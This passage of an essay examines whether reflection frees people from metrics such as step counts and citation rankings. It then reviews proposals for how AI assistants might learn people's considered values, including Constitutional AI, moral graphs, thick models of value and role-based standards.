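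So a disappointing result from a short exercise is weak evidence of what people would want after unlimited reflection. If an academic still wants citations after an hour with a questionnaire, a defender of ideal reflection can argue that she needs another year to reflect. An encouraging result is also weak evidence, because someone who takes fewer raffle tickets this afternoon may take more next week. The experiments are more informative about what Yudkowsky called short distances, where a person changes her mind after hearing something that a friend could explain. At that distance, reflection can apparently stop people from accumulating chocolates they won't eat.

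Short experiments can also show which conditions affect the result. It seems to depend on whether people list reasons, picture a particular death or think about death in general. These differences might disappear over many years, as people have time to think in all of these ways, but only if the order in which they do so doesn't matter.

Following people for longer won't be enough to settle the question, because goals change even without organized reflection. Kasser and colleagues estimate that about half of the variation between people in materialism is stable over six months to two years, and about a fifth over twelve years. If a researcher asked people to reflect for a decade and their goals changed, the researcher would need to know how much those goals would have changed anyway.

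### A direct test

A better experiment would randomly assign both the metric and the reflection. Researchers could recruit adults who want to get fitter and have never worn a fitness tracker. Half would receive a device that displays only their steps, and half would receive one that displays only their minutes with a raised heart rate. They would wear the devices for a year, which is long enough for some to forget their original reason for wanting one.

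The researchers would then ask everyone to put the device away for a month. During that month, a random half of each group would reflect on what they want from exercise. They would get accurate information about both measures, imagine living ordinary weeks in different ways, and talk to an interviewer trained not to favour any answer. The other half would talk to the same interviewers for the same amount of time about something else.

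Afterwards, the researchers would need to look for both kinds of capture. They could test for wholesale capture by asking people what they want from exercise and what they would give up for it. They might also return the devices and offer each person a free dinner with a friend on an evening when going would mean missing a target. They could test for application capture with conjoint analysis. Participants would see pairs of weeks that differ in steps, minutes of raised heart rate, sleep, energy and time with friends, and choose the week in each pair that is better for their fitness. Their choices would show how much weight each person gives to steps, even if she never mentions them.

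Because chance decided who got which device, any large difference between the device groups would be the influence of the metric. The question is whether reflection shrinks that difference. Here are some possible results, with invented numbers for the weight people give to steps, out of 100:

| Possible result | Step-counter group | Heart-rate group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without reflection | 40 | 15 | 25 |
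| Reflection removes the device's influence | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Reflection lowers interest in steps for everyone | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| Reflection strengthens the device's influence | 50 | 10 | 40 |

In the third row, both groups care less about steps than they would have without reflection, but the device someone happened to receive a year earlier affects how much they care just as strongly. A study that only compared people before and after they reflected would miss this effect and count the reflection as a success.

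The experiment would need about 784 people in each of its four groups, or more than 3,100 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a change in the gap of 0.2 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. *Greed, Death, and Values* analysed data from 194 people across its three experiments. Measuring everyone's attitudes at the start would somewhat reduce the number needed.

The researchers could also vary the amount of reflection, from one evening to six months, and check again a year later. If the gap kept shrinking as people reflected for longer, it would be reasonable to guess that ideal reflection would close it. If it stopped shrinking at 15, anyone who thought it would eventually reach zero would have to explain what further reflection would add. In the toy model, the gap could even widen if metrics gain more from their clarity than they lose to experience.

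Even a gap of zero could be misleading, because both devices count something. People in both groups might conclude that steps and heart rates are equally good measures without ever asking whether they feel better physically. The experiment also needs a group who exercise for the year without any device, to show whether people who have tracked a number still expect fitness to be measured by a number.

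## Whether AI systems can learn values by asking for considered ones

A company with millions of users can't run a year-long experiment on each of them, but it can ask them what they want, or tell its AI system to work out what they would want on reflection. An instruction to help people in ways they would endorse on reflection fits naturally into the documents that Anthropic and OpenAI use to guide their models. In Anthropic's method, Constitutional AI, a language model compares possible answers using a list of principles, and the developer trains the assistant on those comparisons.

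*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) calls this approach "values-as-text" and includes OpenAI's Model Spec as an example. It objects that a principle such as "be helpful" doesn't settle what counts as help. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an assistant could help her by giving them, refusing so that she learns, or explaining the ideas without giving the answers. Developers rely on the model to interpret the words sensibly. Models are remarkably good at this, but nobody can verify that their interpretations are correct.

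Adding "on reflection" would narrow the choice, since most students who thought about it would want to learn something. But a student who has come to care only about her grade might still want the answers, however long she thought.

### Asking people what they want to see

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether ranking posts by predicted engagement, such as replies and time spent, gives people what they say they want. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users read both sets in a random order, then said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

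The tweets the algorithm picked expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. They also made users feel worse about those opponents. Users did not prefer the political tweets it picked, although earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spend more time on the platform when the algorithm is on.

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline for each user from the collected tweets that the user had said were most worth seeing. This timeline contained less anger, partisanship and hostility, but it may also have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

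These results support asking users what they want to see, at least for angry political tweets. But the users rated one tweet after another, which is closer to giving quick opinions than to reflecting. Nobody used the third timeline long enough to find out whether it was better. Asking would also do little to help someone who wants followers above all. She might sincerely say she wants to see furious tweets with a hundred thousand likes, because she is studying how to write them.

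People seem to be good at predicting their own ratings. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) reports a study of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, in which members guessed how they would rate a particular film. One guess predicted the later rating better than all the site's own signals combined, and adding it to those signals cut the forecast error by a quarter. Summaries of a member's earlier guesses could not replace a guess about the film itself, so the paper advises platforms to ask people about a specific item while they are deciding on it. However, most members ignored the prompts to guess.

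In this study, a guess counts as accurate if it matches the same person's later rating. An academic who expects to be proud of a paper because of the journal it will appear in, and is proud of it for that reason a year later, has guessed accurately. The advice about timing is also a problem for the woman with the step counter, because when she decides on Thursday evening, the counter on her wrist shows that she is two thousand steps short.

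Kleinberg and colleagues suggested measuring how often people choose to come back, which makes sense for a site that people visit for its videos. But an app with a streak gives people a reason to return every day whether or not they enjoy it, so their visits can't show whether they would want the streak on reflection.

### Asking about steps and dinner

Asking can still settle questions that observing behavior can't, such as whether the woman would rather walk than have dinner with her friend (hypothesis A) or values the dinner more but lets the visible count distract her (hypothesis B).

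Suppose an assistant asks her on Sunday which matters more to her. She would say "dinner" 90% of the time if B is true, and 20% of the time if A is true, out of politeness to her friend. If the assistant initially considered A and B equally likely and she says "dinner", it should be about 82% confident in B. These numbers are invented, but the assistant would learn more from even a fairly unreliable answer than from watching her on a hundred Thursdays.

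She may say "the walk" instead. That fits A, but it also fits hypothesis C, wholesale capture, in which she has come to value a completed count in its own right. Hiding the counter would separate these two, so a question and an experiment together can tell A, B and C apart. Unfortunately, they leave a fourth possibility:

- **Hypothesis D:** Walking is worth 1 to her, dinner is worth 3 and the count is worth nothing. But the count adds 3 to the pull of walking, both when she chooses and when she thinks about what matters to her.

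| Hypothesis | Chance of walking, counter hidden | What she says matters more | Better evening for her, counter visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: she likes walking | 73% | The walk | The walk |
| B: the count distracts her | 12% | Dinner | Dinner |
| C: she values the count | 12% | The walk | The walk |
| D: the count distorts her reflection too | 12% | The walk | Dinner |

C and D predict the same choices and the same answers, but the right evening for her under C is the opposite of the right one under D. When the assistant had only her choices, it had to decide whether a choice was a mistake, and now it has to decide the same about a considered judgment. Asking whether she trusts her judgment wouldn't settle this, because the count may have influenced that answer too.

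The assistant could ask again after she has gone a month without the counter. If she then says "dinner", a defender of D will say she can finally think clearly, while a defender of C will say her values have changed with her circumstances, like those of the cafeteria customer who wants whichever food she sees first.

An assistant that believes her will be right under the first three hypotheses and wrong under D. Believing her seems a better policy than overruling her, because an assistant willing to dismiss one considered answer as distorted could dismiss any other in the same way. But it means the assistant will help a person with wholesale capture protect her streak.

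### Learning what "good scholarship" means

An academic with application capture can truthfully tell an AI assistant that she wants to do good scholarship, but still pick the paper in the more prestigious journal whenever the assistant asks her which of two papers is better.

Combining many people's answers won't necessarily help. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) describe a program that learns a shared meaning for each named value from many people's comparisons, then sorts people into groups that weigh the values differently. They tested it on data about train travel and measured the quality of each learned meaning by its "coherence", the average share of each person's comparisons that it gets right.

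Suppose ten academics each compare the same twenty pairs of papers. The paper that explains more is in the more prestigious journal in half the pairs and in the less prestigious one in the other half. Nine of the academics judge by the journal and one by how much the paper explains. If the program takes "good scholarship" to mean publication in a prestigious journal, it matches nine people perfectly and the tenth half the time, for a coherence of 0.95. If it takes the phrase to mean explaining more, its coherence is only 0.55. So the program will choose the first interpretation, and the judgments of the one academic who could have corrected it will look like noise.

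Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues assume that people in a field usually share an understanding of what their values mean. That is often true, but people in a field can also share a metric, which may have shaped that understanding.

The problem may get worse once the assistant starts making suggestions. If it recommends a project that would suit a famous journal and she accepts, it treats her acceptance as further evidence of what she wants. Edelman and colleagues point out that after a long conversation it is hard to distinguish the preferences a user would have reported on her own from suggestions she went along with.

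Some developers now leave people out and have a language model judge the answers. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* found this so often that its reviewers added a question about whether each paper had consulted any humans. The reviewers worry that the practice will close off other ways for people to contest the values in these systems. A model that has learned from an academic's ratings to judge papers by their journals won't question that standard, whereas she may get bored with the papers she is writing and start to wonder why.

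### Asking what people pay attention to

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried to find out what people mean by words like "scholarship" by asking them what they attend to when they make a choice. With support from OpenAI, they ran a trial with 500 Americans. Participants chose one of three difficult requests to ChatGPT, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion or one from a parent whose son won't do his homework, and said how ChatGPT should respond. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviewed them about what they thought was important.

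In this method, a value is a set of things that a person attends to because doing so is part of living well, not merely as a means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second check expresses a value. If a participant offered a slogan, the chatbot could ask what good thing the slogan protected, ask for a story from the participant's life, or ask about someone the participant admired. It then wrote a short "values card" for the participant to correct. The chatbot produced a card for about 97% of participants, including some who had started with slogans such as "Abortion is murder".

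This interview could reveal application capture, which a list of values can't. If the chatbot asks the academic what she looks at to decide which of two papers is better, she would honestly answer "the journal". If she adds that a good journal is just a quick way to find careful work, the journal is only a means, and the chatbot can then ask what careful work looks like. But if she thinks, as Nguyen once did, that success means publishing in top journals, the journal passes the test and goes on her card.

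The line between means and ends isn't sharp, either. In Clearer Thinking's *Aligning society with our deepest values and sources of meaning* (2024), a podcast interview, Edelman put having a spouse somewhere between the two, because people value certain ways of relating to someone and a life partner is the best way to get them. A young academic could feel the same about rank if she can't see any other way to earn her colleagues' respect.

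In the second stage of the trial, participants read stories by GPT-4 about a person who moves from one value to another, and said whether the person had become wiser. Where most agreed, Klingefjord and colleagues drew an arrow from the first value to the second for that kind of situation. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. The team ranked the values with PageRank, an algorithm that gives an arrow more weight if it comes from a value that other arrows point to.

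About 89% of participants thought their own value had ended up in a fair place. Edelman told Clearer Thinking that on the homework question, many people began with rewards or firm routines, then decided it was wiser to find out what was bothering the child. Nguyen similarly forgot about minutes of screen time once he looked at what his son was doing. The median participant took 15 minutes to complete the whole process, so people can apparently move from a simple rule to a more attentive approach quite quickly. However, none of the questions asked anyone to give up a metric.

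Values based on metrics could be judged wiser in the second stage because of how "wiser" is defined there. One value is wiser than another if a person who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other, for example because it makes clear what was important about the other. Someone with wholesale capture could easily describe her own history that way, saying that she used to want to be healthy in some vague sense and then discovered that she needed ten thousand steps a day. GPT-4 could write a touching story about her, or an equally good one about a man who stopped counting and began to notice how his body felt. Edelman said that the team tried to produce stories in both directions. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet know how far a convincing story can sway people.

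The outcome would also depend on who votes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that academics who judge by journals vote for the journal 80% of the time, and that everyone else does so 30% of the time because the story is persuasive. If *s* is the share of voters who judge by journals, the journal's share of the vote is:

0.8*s* + 0.3(1 − *s*) = 0.3 + 0.5*s*

This exceeds one half when *s* is above 40%, so the journal could win even though most voters don't judge by journals. It would lose if enough people from outside the field voted. Edelman told Clearer Thinking that the team used a stricter rule, dropping an arrow if even about 10% of people thought it pointed the wrong way. Under that rule neither side would win here, and the graph would give the assistant no guidance about journals.

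A more hopeful result is that, on the abortion question, the value most often expressed by women who had considered an abortion rose towards the top of the ranking as Klingefjord and colleagues counted more participants' arrows. Nobody had told the other participants who had this experience. Perhaps academics who have worked both while paying attention to rankings and while ignoring them would be similarly persuasive, but some of them will have found that they preferred paying attention to them.

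### Thick models of value

Edelman and colleagues (2025) extend this method into a broader research programme. They argue that a preference contains no information about why someone has it. A person who puts her career before her relationships looks the same in the data whether she is ambitious or under pressure. Researchers can try to correct preferences by assuming full information or excluding choices made under addiction, for example, but someone still has to choose those conditions.

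Even the choice of questions depends on a view about values. To find out whether someone values integrity, an interviewer has to think of asking about cases where honesty would be unkind. An assistant that only asks the woman whether she prefers long or short walks will never learn about her friend.

Edelman and colleagues would rather state such judgments openly. A "thick model of value" represents a value together with its reasons and its connections to other values, and it restricts what can count as a value in the first place. They compare it to a grammar, which limits how people can build sentences but leaves them free to choose what to say. They group the possible restrictions under four headings, and the woman's wish for an unbroken count does surprisingly well on the first two:

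- A value should be part of living well, and not only a means. She passes, because under hypothesis C she wants the count for itself.
- It should have a connection to real situations or practices. She has planned her evenings around the count for years.
- It should be good for something basic, such as remaining beneficial from many points of view. The count probably fails when she has a sore knee or her friend is about to move abroad. But a violinist's devotion to practice might fail too, if he has a crying baby.
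- It should improve on another value, for instance by correcting a mistake or omission in it. Most people would say that going from "feeling well" to "ten thousand steps" leaves things out. She may say that it corrected her vagueness.

These restrictions can exclude some aims that full information would not. But they exclude the count only if someone other than the woman judges what is beneficial or what has been left out. Edelman and colleagues want to specify the form of values without specifying their content, which is hard to do in a case like hers.

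In one example of a better assistant, a user says she is interested in "healthy living" and the assistant asks what she means. She may care about vitality and the joy of moving rather than improving her biomarkers. The question might be all that someone who has forgotten why she bought a Fitbit needs. A user with application capture will also answer "vitality", but she will use her watch to judge how much of it she has.

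Edelman and colleagues also propose "market intermediaries", AI systems that would bargain on behalf of large groups of consumers. A fitness company, for example, would earn money from its members' lasting vitality instead of from membership fees. Such a contract would require measuring vitality in the same way across thousands of people. The measure would probably be better than a step count, but it would still be a metric, and the company would have a strong incentive to learn how to raise it. Edelman and colleagues list how to measure such things without inviting manipulation as an open question, and they describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

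### Standards for a role

Perhaps an assistant doesn't need to know what the woman really values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences change too much over time and between situations to be the target for a general-purpose assistant. They propose that AI systems instead follow standards suited to their roles, such as assistant or tutor, and that everyone with a stake in a role help negotiate its standards.

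An assistant might be expected to tell the user relevant facts and then do what she decides. On Thursday it would mention that her friend is moving abroad and that the last two thousand steps do nothing for her health. If she still wanted to walk, it would move the dinner to another day. It would never have to choose between hypotheses C and D, and it would stay within the short distance that Yudkowsky recommended for friends.

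This seems the most practical of the proposals for everyday use. It limits how much the assistant can reinforce or counteract the metric's influence, though the metric remains part of her values. Somebody still has to decide which facts are relevant, because an assistant could just as truthfully tell her that she is one evening short of a hundred-day streak.

Many roles, however, already come with metrics. A careers adviser who gets students into the highest-ranked schools that will take them may be doing what students, parents and employers expect. An academic's university and funders also have a stake in her research assistant, and they need a standard they can all interpret the same way. Nguyen's colleagues in the humanities had the same need when they agreed on percentages. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would allow many systems with different standards, so a group of scholars could at least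 agree on an assistant that ignores citations.

### Looking beneath what people say

Edelman prefers to look for values in people's experience. He told Clearer Thinking that people use "values" to mean political banners, norms they want everyone to follow, and ways of living they personally find meaningful. He thinks the ways of living underlie the other two and that people agree about them far more. To check that someone has such a value, he asks for an example of a choice that felt meaningful when they made it.

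This could work well for the academic. She might remember an afternoon fifteen years ago when she saw why a result held, in a paper that almost nobody has cited. That memory is evidence of what she values that doesn't depend on how she now defines good scholarship. But she might instead remember the email accepting her first paper at a famous journal, and the marathon runner will remember finishing in under four hours. A student who never had her own idea of a good education has less to look back on.

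The method may also miss things people care about but have never had to choose. The podcast's host, Spencer Greenberg, said that some people would consider their own instant, painless death terrible, while others would mind only its effect on those they left behind. Edelman doubted that this was a difference in values in his sense, because it was hard to connect with choices that felt meaningful. Greenberg still thought a person could value a long life for its own sake.

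Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives a more general reason to doubt interviews. He argues that most values are implicit, so people rely on them without noticing and can't list them when asked. King Midas, for example, asked for everything he touched to turn to gold because he forgot that he also wanted to eat and to hug the people he loved. If Heylighen is right, a person who describes her values will tend to leave out those she has never had to put into words. Metrics are easier for her to mention because they are already in words.

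Heylighen thinks that language models have picked up many implicit human values from their training text. An assistant's answers might therefore reflect that people tend to regret neglecting their friends, even if the woman never mentions it. But that text also includes a great deal about how to reach ten thousand steps and get into a top-ranked school. Heylighen complains that counting publications leads researchers to publish redundant and half-finished papers, and models learn from those papers too.

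On one view, people's real values are largely genetic and are hidden by the values they profess in order to gain status. If so, an AI system might avoid the influence of metrics more directly, by ignoring what the academic says about citations and serving what she has wanted all along. It would first have to find out what she wants, and one suggestion is to look for the values that make a person seem most like a rational agent.

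That goes back to inferring values from behaviour, which favours the metric. The woman plans her week well and usually gets what she wants if she values the count, but she makes a mistake on 73% of Thursdays if she values dinner more.

The fact that nobody is born wanting a step count doesn't show that a person who wants one really values something older and broader, such as health or approval. Nobody is born wanting to play the violin or to understand how cells divide, either. An assistant that treated the step count as only a means to approval would have to treat those desires the same way, and might offer someone who wants to play the violin easier ways to win approval.

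The commenter who asked about the ghost's desire for status also worried that when people ask an AI system to help them become more moral, they may partly mean that they want fewer doubts about the moral beliefs they already hold. An academic could likewise ask her assistant to help her stop feeling guilty about chasing citations. If she has thought about it and means it, an assistant that serves considered wishes has a reason to help her. It could first ask her about the afternoon when she understood the result, which might or might not change her mind.
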